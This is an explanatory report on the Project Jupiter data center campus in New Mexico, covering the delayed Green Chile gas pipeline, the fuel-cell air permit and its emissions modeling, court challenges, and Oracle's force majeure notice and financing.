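Experts cited by KANW (2026) say one day's gas at the pipeline's full capacity would heat Española, a New Mexico town of more than 10,000 people, for a winter. Bowling (2026) notes in *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* that the fuel cells can also use biogas. But even a large landfill produces only thousands of dekatherms a day, and the biogas would also need a pipeline.

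### The route and the permissions it needs

Energy Transfer, a Dallas company, owns Transwestern. The Federal Register (2026) describes the Green Chile pipeline as 24 inches in diameter and 17.77 miles long, with an estimated cost of $60.2 million. The customer, Green Chile Ventures, will use the gas to generate power for the data center. The pipeline costs less than 0.04% of the $165 billion reported for the campus, so cost is not causing the delay.

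The pipeline would run within Doña Ana County and take gas from the El Paso Natural Gas Company's existing system, according to the *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines. News reports often describe the gas as coming "from El Paso", which could be mistaken for the Texas city.

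KANW (2026) reports that Energy Transfer is also planning more than 500 miles of pipeline to serve data centers in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Green Chile fits into that plan but doesn't depend on the longer line, because it connects to an existing system.

| Who decides | What Transwestern needs | Action so far |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Approval to build and operate the pipeline | Turned a fast-track request into a full application, then published an environmental assessment |
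| US Bureau of Land Management | Right to cross 16 miles of public land | Authorized the crossing after a 14-day review |
| New Mexico State Land Office | Two rights-of-way and a business lease for about 0.6 mile | Refused in March and July 2026 |
| State Historic Preservation Office | A finding that the work would affect no historic properties, for the fast track | Transwestern never filed one |
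| Private landowners | Right to cross about a mile | Settled by private agreement |

Federal land was the easy part of the pipeline route to secure. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* describes an emergency procedure that, according to KANW, cut the review from a year to two weeks. The Bureau controls about 90% of the route, but the pipeline can't deliver any gas if even 0.63 mile of it is missing.

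### Two refusals and a missing document

Transwestern first tried a fast federal procedure. Under a "blanket certificate", a pipeline company can notify FERC of a project and go ahead if nobody objects by a set date. If someone objects and doesn't withdraw the objection within 30 days, FERC treats the notice as a full application. Transwestern filed its notice on January 29, and the deadline for objections was April 13.

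Three environmental groups objected, arguing that Transwestern couldn't use a blanket certificate for this pipeline (Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *Green Chile Pipeline Triggers Protest*). FERC's own staff objected on April 13, the day Bloom and Oracle announced the 2.8 GW agreement. The staff wrote that Transwestern had left out the finding on historic properties (FERC's *Transwestern Pipeline Company, LLC; Notice of Staff Protest*, 2026). Transwestern had until May 13 to complete the paperwork but didn't, so the fast track ended.

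Oracle told FERC in May that "time is of the essence", Stan reports. Transwestern may not have had time for the necessary survey, or the survey may have found sites that needed protection. Either way, losing the fast track would have delayed the pipeline even if the state had cooperated.

Energy Transfer applied to the New Mexico State Land Office on February 14 for a five-year lease on 0.63 mile of trust land, according to the Durango Herald. The office turned it down in March, and KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) made the refusal public on April 1. Energy Transfer asked the land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, to reconsider, but she refused again in a letter dated July 14, according to the State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request* (2026).

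D'Ammassa (2026) reports in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* that Garcia Richard cited minimal revenue for the trust land among her reasons for blocking the pipeline. Stan quotes her as calling the burden on New Mexico's water and natural resources "extreme" and approval of the pipeline "literally doubling down on dangerous emissions".

Energy Transfer could answer the first objection by paying more. Delay costs Oracle and the developers so much that they could afford to pay generously for 0.63 mile. The water objection is weaker if Oracle's low estimates for the operating campus are right, although construction has used a lot of water. The emissions objection is harder to answer, because fuel cells still release carbon dioxide. Garcia Richard refused again 11 weeks after Oracle dropped the turbines, so the cleaner plan didn't change her mind.

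After that refusal, Oracle said the project remained on schedule, according to Oladimeji. A month later, on August 14, Transwestern told FERC that the pipeline would start operating on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026.

### The attorney general's challenge

FERC's staff published the environmental assessment in September. On October 5 the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called it inadequate because it left out the effects of Project Jupiter itself. He argued that the pipeline's only purpose is to supply the campus, according to *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026). He also argued that FERC can't rely on a short assessment if a project could have significant foreseeable effects. FERC would then have to prepare a full environmental impact statement, which often takes a year or more.

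Torrez is right that the pipeline and the campus depend on each other, because Green Chile has one customer and the fuel cells have no other large source of gas. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing one project doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects connected to it. Torrez would therefore have to persuade a court that the pipeline and the campus are effectively one project.

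Opponents who formally joined the FERC case can ask the agency to reconsider an approval and then go to a federal appeals court. An appeal doesn't stop construction unless FERC or the court orders a halt, so the legal challenge threatens the schedule less than the missing state land does.

### Why February 2027 is probably too early

Transwestern originally planned to deliver gas by August 15, 2026. It could have started construction on April 14 if nobody had objected, which suggests it expected the work to take roughly 123 days.

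*Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that Oracle was still waiting for approval of the pipeline on October 10. Only 114 days remained until the new date of February 1, so the schedule was already tight. Under FERC's schedule, other federal agencies, and state agencies using federal powers, had until December 3 to decide. If construction started that day and took 123 days, the pipeline would be ready on April 5, 2027.

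The December deadline doesn't apply to FERC's own decision, and it probably doesn't apply to the State Land Office, because the office is acting as a landowner. Once FERC allows construction, crews could build the rest of the pipeline first and leave the state parcel for last. April is therefore possible, but only if the land dispute ends during the winter.

### The choices that remain

Oracle, Transwestern or their opponents have proposed some of the options in the table, while the others are only possibilities. The times are estimates. Every option that uses the fuel cells also needs the air permit.

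| Option | Who has raised it | Time to first gas or power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route with the state's consent | Transwestern | Spring 2027 at the earliest | Two refusals |
| Planned route by condemning state land | Possible under federal law | Mid-2027 or later | FERC approval, then a court case |
| Detour over federal and private land | Trade press | Mid-2027 or later | New surveys and permissions |
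| Gas by truck | Oracle is considering it | Weeks to months after the air permit | Hundreds of deliveries a day at full scale |
| Smaller first phase, using trucks | Possible | Weeks to months after the air permit | Leaves most of the campus idle |
| Large grid connection | Oracle, but for selling power | Several years | New lines, substations and power plants |
| Mostly solar, with a small gas plant | Opponents | Two years or more | Tens of thousands of acres |

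#### Getting past the state land

The simplest solution may be a change of commissioner. Garcia Richard's second term expires at the end of 2026, and her successor could reconsider the application in January 2027. A successor who shares her view of the emissions might also refuse it.

A pipeline company could also use federal law to overcome a refusal. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a company with a FERC certificate can take state land through the courts in return for payment (National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Natural Gas Pipelines' Authority to Exercise Eminent Domain* (2021)). Judges often let pipeline companies start work before the price is settled. But New Mexico could fight the case, and a court victory doesn't guarantee a pipeline. PennEast abandoned its project three months after winning because it still lacked other permits.

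A detour would avoid that fight. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Mexico Blocks Pipeline Segment for Project Jupiter Data Center* raised the possibility of a new route after the first refusal. At the planned pipeline's average cost, each extra mile would add about $3.4 million, a trivial amount for a campus this size. The Bureau of Land Management could probably approve its part quickly, as it did before. But FERC would have to review the change, and crews would need to survey the new ground for historic sites and wildlife. Any private landowner on the detour could also hold out for a high price.

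#### Gas by truck

Oracle has trucked gas to a data center in Salt Lake City for more than a year, Gentin reports, citing Bloomberg, so a temporary supply can last a long time. The data center is probably the Utah site where Bloom installed its first fuel cells for Oracle in 55 days. If so, trucking explains how the plant could start so quickly without a new pipeline.

Project Jupiter would need far more gas. A tanker of liquefied natural gas typically carries about 10,000 gallons, or roughly 830 dekatherms. At 1.6 GW, with new cells, the campus would need

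223,000 ÷ 830 ≈ 270 tankers per day,

or one every five minutes or so, around the clock. Trailers of compressed gas carry less, so Oracle would need even more of them. It would also need a supplier that could liquefy or compress that much gas, plus storage for the hours when deliveries run late.

Supplying a first phase of 100 MW would take about 17 tanker trucks a day, which is much more practical. Oracle could use this phase to test the fuel cells and start renting out some computers before the pipeline opens. But 100 MW is about 6% of the campus's likely demand. Trucked gas could help Oracle say that the site had opened on time, but OpenAI would still lack most of the computing it expects.

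#### Grid power and solar

Powering the campus from the grid would require a far larger connection than the small substation Oracle has planned. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has had a peak demand of around 2.4 GW in recent years, so a 1.6 GW campus would raise that peak by about two-thirds. The utility would need new power plants and transmission lines, both of which would take years to build.

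Some opponents would accept a smaller pipeline. Baake, who explained the environmental groups' protest in KRWG's *Environmental groups file protest against pipeline to power Project Jupiter* (2026), said they would probably consider it a victory if the developers proposed almost all solar power with a very small gas plant as backup. That would cut emissions much more than the switch to fuel cells did. But supplying 1.6 GW around the clock from solar panels and batteries would take about 38,000 acres, or 27 times the area of the site. The developers would have to find that land and redesign the power plant while their finished buildings stood idle.

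## The air permit and the campus's emissions

Besides a gas supply, the developers need an air permit from the New Mexico Environment Department, and state rules forbid them to build the power plant until they have it. The fuel cells should qualify fairly easily, because they would emit 92.5% less NOx than the turbines in the earlier plan. Greenhouse gas emissions would fall much less. At the start of December 2026, the state had not yet held its hearing on the permit.

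### What the permit limits

An air permit limits how much of each pollutant a plant can release. It usually also limits fuel or output, which are easier to measure every day. Regulators start with the plant's potential emissions, the amount it would release if it ran at full capacity all year. A company that expects to use only part of its capacity can lower this figure by accepting a binding limit.

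The rules that apply to a plant depend on its potential emissions. The table shows the main thresholds for a plant like Project Jupiter's in New Mexico, in US tons (2,000 pounds).

| Potential emissions of any one pollutant | What the owner needs |
|---|---|
| More than 25 tons a year | A state construction permit |
| 100 tons a year or more | Also a Title V operating permit, which puts all of the plant's air rules into one document |
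| 250 tons a year or more | Also a federal review, Prevention of Significant Deterioration, which requires the best available pollution controls and can add years |

The US Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that greenhouse gas emissions alone can't trigger the federal review. A plant can therefore release millions of tons of carbon dioxide a year and still count as a minor source for that review.

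The turbine plan called for two plants, each just below the 250-ton threshold. One permit application listed 248.9 tons of NOx a year and the other 249.97 tons. Both plants had the same applicant and would have served the same campus. If regulators had counted them as one plant, its NOx emissions would have been almost twice the threshold. The fuel cells avoid that problem because their emissions are much lower.

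### The old and new plans compared

The New Mexico Environment Department's *New Source Review Permit* (2026), a draft dated July 29, gives the figures for the fuel cells.

| | Two turbine plants | Fuel cells | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 2,210 MW | 2,462 MW | 11% higher |
| NOx, tons per year | 248.9 + 249.97 = 498.87 | 37.2 | 92.5% lower |
| CO2e, tons per year | Over 14 million | 8,820,970 | At least 37% lower |

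Oracle's claim that fuel cells cut NOx by 92% is correct for permitted emissions. The reduction is slightly larger per megawatt-hour, about 93%, because the fuel-cell plant has more capacity.

The fuel cells would also emit up to 161.2 tons of carbon monoxide a year, 124.0 tons of volatile organic compounds (which help form ozone) and 75.4 tons of fine particles. The first two exceed 100 tons, so the plant will need a Title V permit. Owners usually apply for one within a year of starting up, so this requirement shouldn't delay first power. No pollutant comes close to 250 tons.

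The draft permit limits output to 21,567,164 MWh a year. But running every fuel cell at full power all year would produce

2,462 MW × 8,760 hours = 21,567,120 MWh,

so the limit has no practical effect. The limit on gas is a little stricter. At 136,782 million cubic feet a year, or about 375 million a day, it would use about 97% of the planned pipeline's capacity. With cells at Bloom's lifetime average heat rate, that much gas would support about 2.27 GW. A campus that uses about 1.6 GW wouldn't reach either limit.

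The draft permit also allows only fuel cells to generate power at the plant, even for backup, and bans temporary and portable sources of pollution. If the project ran late, the developers would need another permit to run turbines or diesel generators on the site while Bloom finished its work. The draft also limits the fuel cells to natural gas, so Oracle would probably have to amend the permit before switching to the hydrogen or biogas it has mentioned.

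### Why press reports say 10 million tons

In mid-July, D’Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, reported projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year. The draft permit appeared 12 days later with a figure of 8.82 million. The difference is probably a safety margin. According to Wallack, in *Issues with Air Permit*, a public comment opposing the project, the consultants who prepared the application added 15% to their emission estimates. Adding 15% to the draft permit's figure gives

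8,820,970 × 1.15 ≈ 10.14 million tons.

The draft permit's limits on other pollutants support this explanation. Its reference rate for NOx testing is 0.003 pounds per megawatt-hour, the same as on Bloom's data sheet, but its annual NOx limit of 37.2 tons works out to 0.00345 pounds per megawatt-hour, exactly 15% more. The limits for carbon monoxide, volatile organic compounds and particles include the same margin. The state seems to have kept the margin for these pollutants and removed it for greenhouse gases.

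The official notice in May gave little indication of either total. It listed greenhouse gas emissions only as more than 75,000 tons a year, a figure that is less than 1% of the amount in the draft permit.

At 2.45 GW all year, the permit figure implies

8,820,970 tons × 2,000 pounds ÷ (2,450 MW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 822 pounds of CO2e per MWh.

The draft's exact capacity of 2,462 MW gives 818 pounds of carbon dioxide. Bloom's data sheet implies about 680 pounds for new cells and 834 pounds over their lifetime, so the state's figure realistically accounts for wear.

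### How much greenhouse gas emissions would really fall

The 37% reduction is less certain than the reduction in NOx, because the 14 million tons for the turbines was a ceiling that they probably couldn't have reached. Each million Btu of natural gas produces about 0.0585 US tons of carbon dioxide. Burning all the gas that the planned pipeline can carry would therefore produce

400,000 million Btu × 365 × 0.0585 ≈ 8.5 million tons a year.

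The turbines would have needed about 64% more gas than that to emit 14 million tons. The figure implies roughly 1,450 pounds per megawatt-hour, nearly twice the rate of an efficient combined-cycle plant. Either the applicant assumed very inefficient turbines or included a large allowance for other emissions.

A fairer comparison assumes that both plans produce 1.6 GW all year. Fuel cells would then emit about 5.7 million tons of greenhouse gases, small turbines that don't recover their exhaust heat about 8.5 million, and an efficient combined-cycle plant about 5.3 million. The switch could have cut emissions by a third or slightly increased them, depending on which turbines the developers would have used.

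The output limit that Oracle and Yucca offered in October would reduce permitted emissions by about 35%, to the same 5.7 million tons, which is about 59% below the turbine plan's ceiling. But much of that reduction comes from giving up permission to generate power that the campus doesn't need, and the developers could have offered a similar limit for turbines.

Leaks could add to the total. The draft permit requires at least 98% of the gas entering the plant to reach the fuel cells. If the other 2% escaped, the plant would lose about 58,000 tons of methane a year at the maximum gas use. Methane warms the climate about 28 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century, so the leak would be equivalent to

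58,000 × 28 ≈ 1.6 million tons of carbon dioxide.

That is 18% of the draft permit's greenhouse gas total, although the total may already include some methane. Leaks that large are unlikely in a well-run plant, but they would be hard to measure. The draft requires gas meters accurate to within 2%, so an error in the readings could be as large as the leak.

Even without leaks, the campus would be a major new source of greenhouse gases. According to Wallack, El Paso Electric emitted 3.1 million tons in 2025, and PNM, New Mexico's largest electric utility, emitted 5.3 million in 2022. The fuel cells would emit slightly more than the two utilities combined at full output, and more than either one alone at 1.6 GW.

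New Mexico and nearby El Paso, Texas, adopted climate plans that don't count these emissions. Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje (2026), in *New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans*, report that both plans also left out two large data centers in El Paso, one under construction for Meta and one planned at the Fort Bliss Army post. Regulators have mostly considered the three projects separately, partly because they are in different states. New Mexico law sets targets for cutting greenhouse gases, but the state can't regulate a data center a few hundred yards across the Texas border.

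### How the state modeled local pollution

A plant can stay within its annual limits and still cause unhealthy air nearby, depending on the wind and the height of its stacks. Trinity Consultants, working for the developers, therefore used a dispersion model, a computer program that estimates where pollution will travel and how concentrated it will be. State staff reviewed the results in June.

The model treats the plant as 2,275 exhaust stacks, each 30 feet high and serving a cluster of Energy Servers that averages about 1.1 MW. The exhaust leaves at 350 degrees Fahrenheit and about 16 feet per second. The model calculates pollutant concentrations at thousands of points, using five years of weather records from Sunland Park, a city about six miles away. The points extend 50 kilometers from the plant and are 50 meters apart along the fence and up to two kilometers apart farther away.

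The reviewers first compared the plant's own contribution with a "significance level", below which regulators don't require further study. Nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and sulfur dioxide stayed below that level. For particles, the modelers added pollution from nearby sources and the background level at a Sunland Park school to the plant's contribution, then compared the total with the federal health standard. PM2.5 means particles up to 2.5 micrometers across, and PM10 includes particles up to 10 micrometers. The concentrations are in micrograms per cubic meter.

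| Pollutant and averaging time | From the plant | Total, where required | Limit used | Percentage of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5, annual | 0.75 | 8.20 | 12 (health standard) | 68% |
| PM2.5, 24 hours | 3.18 | 27.5 | 35 (health standard) | 79% |
| PM10, 24 hours | 4.92 | 78.1 | 150 (health standard) | 52% |
| Nitrogen dioxide, 1 hour | 5.68 | Not required | 7.52 (significance level) | 76% |
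| Ozone, 8 hours | 1.55 | Not required | 1.96 (significance level) | 79% |

Most of the particle pollution in the totals is already in the air. The plant would add about 9% to the annual total for fine particles at the most affected point, near its western fence. Staff at the New Mexico Environment Department concluded in their review that the plant would meet the standards and that "the permit can be issued".

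However, the reviewers used an annual PM2.5 standard of 12 micrograms. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the standard to 9 micrograms in 2024, though it later asked a court to cancel the change. The modeled total would be 91% of the stricter standard, leaving much less room for error.

Ozone is the other sensitive result because Sunland Park already exceeds a federal ozone standard. The campus is outside the area where stricter rules apply, and its modeled ozone increase was small enough to pass, but not by a wide margin.

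### Doubled estimates and tests on a small unit

In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that department staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling. Estimated concentrations can rise even if the plant's emissions stay the same, for example if the modelers move the stacks or change how buildings affect the wind.

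If the plant's contribution in the June results doubled, total annual PM2.5 would rise from 8.20 to 8.95 micrograms, well within the old standard but only just within the stricter one. The 24-hour total would rise to 30.7 micrograms, still below the standard of 35. One-hour nitrogen dioxide would exceed the significance level, so the developers would have to include other sources and the background level in their analysis. The plant would probably still pass, because its doubled contribution would be only about 6% of the federal health standard.

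The emails are therefore a good reason to check the modeling again at the hearing, but they don't show that the plant would break an air standard. The department said publicly in June that the plant complied. In October the developers offered the output limit, which should also lower concentrations if the fuel cells emit less in every hour. With the limit, doubling the estimate would put it about 30% above the June figure.

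Wallack objects to the emission rates used in the model. The rates come from three four-hour tests in 2026 on a 65 kW unit, while the plant is about 37,000 times as large. Wallack takes the 15% safety margin as a sign that the consultants weren't confident in their numbers.

The test unit's size is a weaker objection than it sounds, because Bloom builds its Energy Servers from 65 kW power modules and the test covered the part that Bloom would repeat across the campus. Regulators would learn much less about a large turbine from a test of a small one, because the two are different machines. Wallack also exaggerates in calling the plant 1,000 times as large as Bloom's largest installation, since it would be about 300 times as large as Bloom's off-grid plant for Coherent.

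A bigger problem is that twelve hours of testing can't show how emissions change as the cells wear out over several years or as the AI computers' power demand fluctuates. A 15% margin may not cover those changes.

The draft permit deals with part of this problem by requiring tests after the fuel cells start running. Each quarter, the operator must test 1% of the clusters that have recently reached normal production, but no fewer than six, or all of them if there are fewer than six. Later tests must begin with the least efficient clusters, which are probably the most worn. If the early results are at least 25% below the reference rates, the operator can cut testing to two clusters a year from each year's group.

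After that, a cluster could emit almost ten times the reference rate without triggering a return to wider testing. But the operator must apply the highest recent test result to the entire plant when calculating its annual emissions. One very high result could put the plant's calculated emissions over its limit, which gives Bloom a strong reason to fix the cluster and test it again.

Wallack also asks why the plant has no pollution controls on its exhaust. He estimates that catalysts could remove more than 90% of the NOx and carbon monoxide. That would cut NOx emissions by at most about 34 tons a year, and the usual NOx catalysts work best in exhaust hotter than 350 degrees. Controlling carbon monoxide would remove more pollution, though its modeled concentrations are already only a few percent of the level that requires further study.

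### Bloom's claim that it needs no air permit

Sridhar's statement in October that Bloom's systems don't need an air permit is wrong for Project Jupiter. The draft permit lists Bloom as the operator of a plant that needs both a construction permit and a Title V permit. In a letter to Yucca in May, the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) quoted a state rule that "no construction, modification, or installation shall begin prior to issuance of the permit."

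The claim is more accurate for Bloom's smaller plants. Carbon monoxide would be the first pollutant to reach New Mexico's 25-ton threshold. At the rate in the draft permit, that would happen at about

25 ÷ 161.2 × 2,462 MW ≈ 382 MW.

Bloom's average installation, at about 1.25 MW, is far too small to need this permit. Other states have lower thresholds, so even the 2.6 MW site in Delaware needed a permit. A more accurate sales claim would be that low emissions often make a permit unnecessary or easier to get. That can be an advantage, as it was for the Texas plant that got its permit in 26 days, but it doesn't help much if many residents oppose the project and the state holds a hearing.

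### From the application to the Supreme Court

Yucca applied on April 27, the day the developers withdrew the turbine applications. The department declared the application complete on May 27 and said it intended to issue the permit by August 25. It charged a $16,170 fee. Under state rules, the department holds a hearing if its secretary finds significant public interest.

By early July the permit had drawn plenty of interest, but some of the apparent support was suspect. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* that three residents said their names appeared on letters in favor of the permit after canvassers for the project approached them. State representative Cristina Parajón said someone had submitted comments in her name and her aide's, using official legislative email addresses. A Taos town councilor and an Albuquerque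 city councilor also said they hadn't written the supportive comments under their names.

The public comment period ended on July 6, and the next day the department confirmed that its secretary, James Kenney, had ordered a hearing. Nobody has publicly identified who submitted the officials' comments. In October, Attorney General Torrez told Kenney that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise*). False comments give opponents another reason to question whether the process was fair, though they don't make the emission figures wrong.

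The department first scheduled the hearing for October 19 in Sunland Park. *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September* (Bowling, 2026) reports that at the end of July the department moved it up to September 14, and that environmental lawyers complained they were being rushed. The change gave them five fewer weeks to examine the evidence.

The environmental group New Energy Economy asked the New Mexico Supreme Court to intervene, arguing that opponents didn't have enough time to investigate the technical evidence. On August 23 the court unanimously paused the permit case while it considered the request. Willis (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*, notes that the order didn't decide whether the group was right. The court also halted the emergency well that night, in a separate case.

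Willis (2026) reported on August 24, in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias*, that the hearing officer, Max Shepherd, had also stepped aside after environmental groups accused him of bias. Yucca asked the court to lift the pause temporarily so that the parties could keep filing documents and the state could appoint a new hearing officer. The court unanimously refused, according to Salas (2026) in *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers to lift air*.

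On September 17 the court rejected New Energy Economy's challenge and let the permit case resume. KUNM's *FRI* (2026) reports that the court turned down two environmental groups' challenges that day. By then the developers had missed their September hearing. Bowling reports that a new hearing officer later scheduled the hearing to begin on December 7, with the first day reserved for public comment, and set separate hearings in October on legal motions.

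The court's pause lasted 25 days, but the hearing moved back by 12 weeks. Replacing the hearing officer and restarting the preparations must have taken much of the remaining time. The developers' attempt to speed up the hearing probably also delayed it, because opponents would have had a weaker case for asking the court to step in if the hearing had kept its original October date.

### The request for delay, and when a permit could come

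The December hearing was set for two weeks after the department's November 23 deadline for a decision, which was already 90 days past its original target. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported on October 30 that neither the department nor the hearing officer would make an official ruling on the unrealistic timeline.

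Yucca solved that problem by waiving the deadline, but Gentin reported that the developers and the department also asked for a later hearing. The most recently scheduled date is still December 7, but the hearing is unlikely to begin then if the hearing officer grants their request.

If the request is meant to give the developers time to correct the modeling or write the new output limit into the permit, the delay could prevent a successful appeal later. The developers also have less reason to hurry while the pipeline is late.

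The September plan left 70 days between the start of the hearing and the deadline for a decision. If the state needs that long again, a hearing on December 7 would lead to a decision around February 15, 2027. A hearing in late January would lead to a decision in early April, which is about the earliest the pipeline could open. Opponents could then appeal to the state's Environmental Improvement Board.

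Bloom could start installing fuel cells only after the permit arrived. If the permit came in early April and Bloom matched its 55-day pace in Utah, the first fuel cells could run around the end of May. This first phase would be perhaps 100 MW or less, and it would need gas delivered by truck if the pipeline still wasn't open.

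## Who pays if Project Jupiter is late

Oracle would bear most of the cost if Project Jupiter opened late. It can't cancel its lease, it has to find the power, and it pays the interest on about $18 billion that banks are lending for construction. The force majeure notice it sent in September 2026 could postpone part of the rent for up to three years, but Oracle would still owe rent for the full lease term afterward.

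### Who borrows, who builds and what Oracle pays

About 20 banks agreed in November 2025 to lend roughly $18 billion for the campus, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ recruited the other banks and planned to sell the debt. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, BNN Bloomberg reports. If those figures are complete, the financing is about 86% debt. Sun (2025) describes 80% as typical of Blue Owl's data center deals, so Jupiter would have a slightly smaller share of equity than usual to absorb losses.

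A fact sheet from Rep. Arrington's office (2025) lists Orion Digital Infrastructure as a development partner alongside Blue Owl's STACK Infrastructure.

The banks made a project finance loan, which means they expect repayment from the project's own income, in this case Oracle's rent over an 18-year lease. Mark (2026), in *$ORCL’s New Mexico Data Center Lease has “Hell-or-High-Water” Terms*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Oracle must pay rent whether or not the site has power. Such terms let the banks lend based mainly on whether Oracle can pay, without judging whether New Mexico will allow a gas pipeline.

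Oracle's payments come in two stages. During construction it covers the debt costs and pays a lower rent, which gives Blue Owl 9% a year on its equity. After completion the rent rises and Blue Owl's return goes up to about 11%:

during construction: $3 billion × 9% = $270 million a year

after completion: $3 billion × 11% = $330 million a year.

The debt costs are much larger. The loan's interest rate isn't public, but at 6.5%, for example, interest on the $18 billion would be about $1.17 billion a year once the developer has borrowed all of it.

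None of this money comes from the county's $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds. Under Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025), Oracle America buys up to $125 billion of the bonds. The proceeds pay for property that the county leases to Green Chile Ventures, another Oracle company, whose rent repays the bonds. The two companies publish joint accounts and can cancel out what they owe each other, so little cash has to change hands. Much of the $125 billion is probably for computers, since Blue Owl and the banks are financing the buildings. Green Chile is also waiting for the gas, as the pipeline's only customer.

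### What Oracle asked for

Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the Blue Owl unit developing the campus, citing potential delays in securing power. Bloomberg first reported the notice on September 24, according to KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. Oracle wants to put off payments if the campus doesn't open in 2028 as planned, but it isn't trying to leave as the main tenant. These details come from unnamed people, because neither company has published the notice or the lease.

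Oracle said the same day that it was "fully committed to New Mexico" (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). It also told Reuters that it was "reimagining" the power plan, without explaining what would change.

Accounts of the possible relief differ a little. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* relays Bloomberg's version, in which Oracle could delay rent for three years if both sides agree that a force majeure event affected the power supply. Oracle would still cover other costs in the meantime and owe the full lease term later. In the Reuters version, which BNN Bloomberg carried, Oracle pays the lower rent for longer before the higher rent starts. Both versions fit a lease that Oracle can't cancel but whose full rent can start late.

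The rent relief may not be worth much to Oracle. Based on Blue Owl's reported returns, the two rents differ by only $60 million a year. If the full rent also has to repay the $18 billion loan, postponing it would temporarily save Oracle more. Repaying the loan over 18 years takes an average of $1 billion a year, which would bring the postponed amount to about $1.06 billion a year.

### Would a late permit or pipeline qualify?

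A force majeure clause gives only the relief its wording allows. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a company invoking one must identify an event the clause covers and show that this event, rather than some other problem, stopped it from meeting a particular obligation. The company must also give notice on time and try to work around the disruption. Even then, the clause might extend a construction deadline without excusing rent.

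Whether Oracle's lease excuses a delay also depends on which state's law governs it, which isn't public. New York courts read force majeure clauses narrowly and generally excuse a company only if the clause specifically includes the event. Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording between sophisticated companies.

| Cause of delay | Why it might qualify | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
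| The State Land Office's two refusals | Oracle doesn't control the state's decision | A detour or a court case might get around it |
| The pipeline company's missing historic-properties finding | Another company left it out | Incomplete paperwork is an ordinary business risk |
| The state Supreme Court's pause on the air permit | A court ordered it | It lasted 25 days and ended long before 2028 |
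| The new air permit application | The state sets the timetable | Oracle chose to switch to fuel cells |

Blue Owl could also argue that Oracle foresaw the trouble. Quinn Emanuel lists power constraints, permitting delays and community opposition among the risks that companies now struggle to call unforeseen. Oracle had probably signed the lease by November 2025, when the banks agreed to lend. In the county's bond agreement that month, both Oracle companies accepted the risk that two pending lawsuits could void the bonds and their tax breaks. Green Chile Ventures also stated that all the permits the project needed "have been obtained or will be obtained in due course." The lawsuits weren't about gas, but Oracle knew from them that the campus had determined opponents.

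That argument is weaker if the lease lists power delays as a qualifying event, as Bloomberg's description suggests. The companies would then have agreed in advance how to share the risk.

Oracle would still have to show that it looked for other ways to power the site. In a Texas case that Quinn Emanuel cites, wind farm owners couldn't escape a contract to supply electricity just because their own turbines had stopped, since they could have bought power elsewhere. Oracle's interest in trucking gas to the campus should help it show that it looked for alternatives.

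The campus isn't late yet. If it gets gas and its air permit in spring 2027, it could still open in 2028. Oracle had good reason to give notice early, because some contracts allow only days to do so; Quinn Emanuel mentions one with a ten-day limit. But a company that claims too much in its notice can be treated as having announced that it will break the contract. That risk may explain why an Oracle spokesperson said that such notices don't by themselves establish a delay.

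### What has happened since

Blue Owl hasn't publicly challenged the notice. Its spokesman said the two companies were "fully aligned" and that their financial commitments hadn't changed. The notice didn't put the construction loan into default, according to people briefed on it. By early December neither company had announced a settlement, a lawsuit or an agreement that a force majeure event had occurred.

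Oracle still acts like a company that intends to stay. On October 23 it announced more than $994 million in contracts for New Mexico businesses (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*). Some of those contracts probably predate the notice, so the total doesn't show how much Oracle has committed since September.

### What a one-year delay would cost each party

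#### Oracle

The campus will probably use about 1.6 GW. At $11 billion of rental income per gigawatt a year, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's estimate, opening all of it a year late would mean

1.6 GW × $11 billion = $17.6 billion

of missed revenue that year. Whether Oracle loses this money or only receives it later depends on its contract with OpenAI, which isn't public. If OpenAI pays for a set number of years from the day each building opens, the income moves back a year. If the contract ends on a fixed date, Oracle loses a year's income for good.

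Meanwhile, Oracle would keep paying about $1.4 billion a year in interest and construction-stage rent, assuming the same 6.5% rate. If it had already bought chips that last five years, every $10 billion worth would lose about $2 billion in value over a year idle, unless Oracle sent them to another site.

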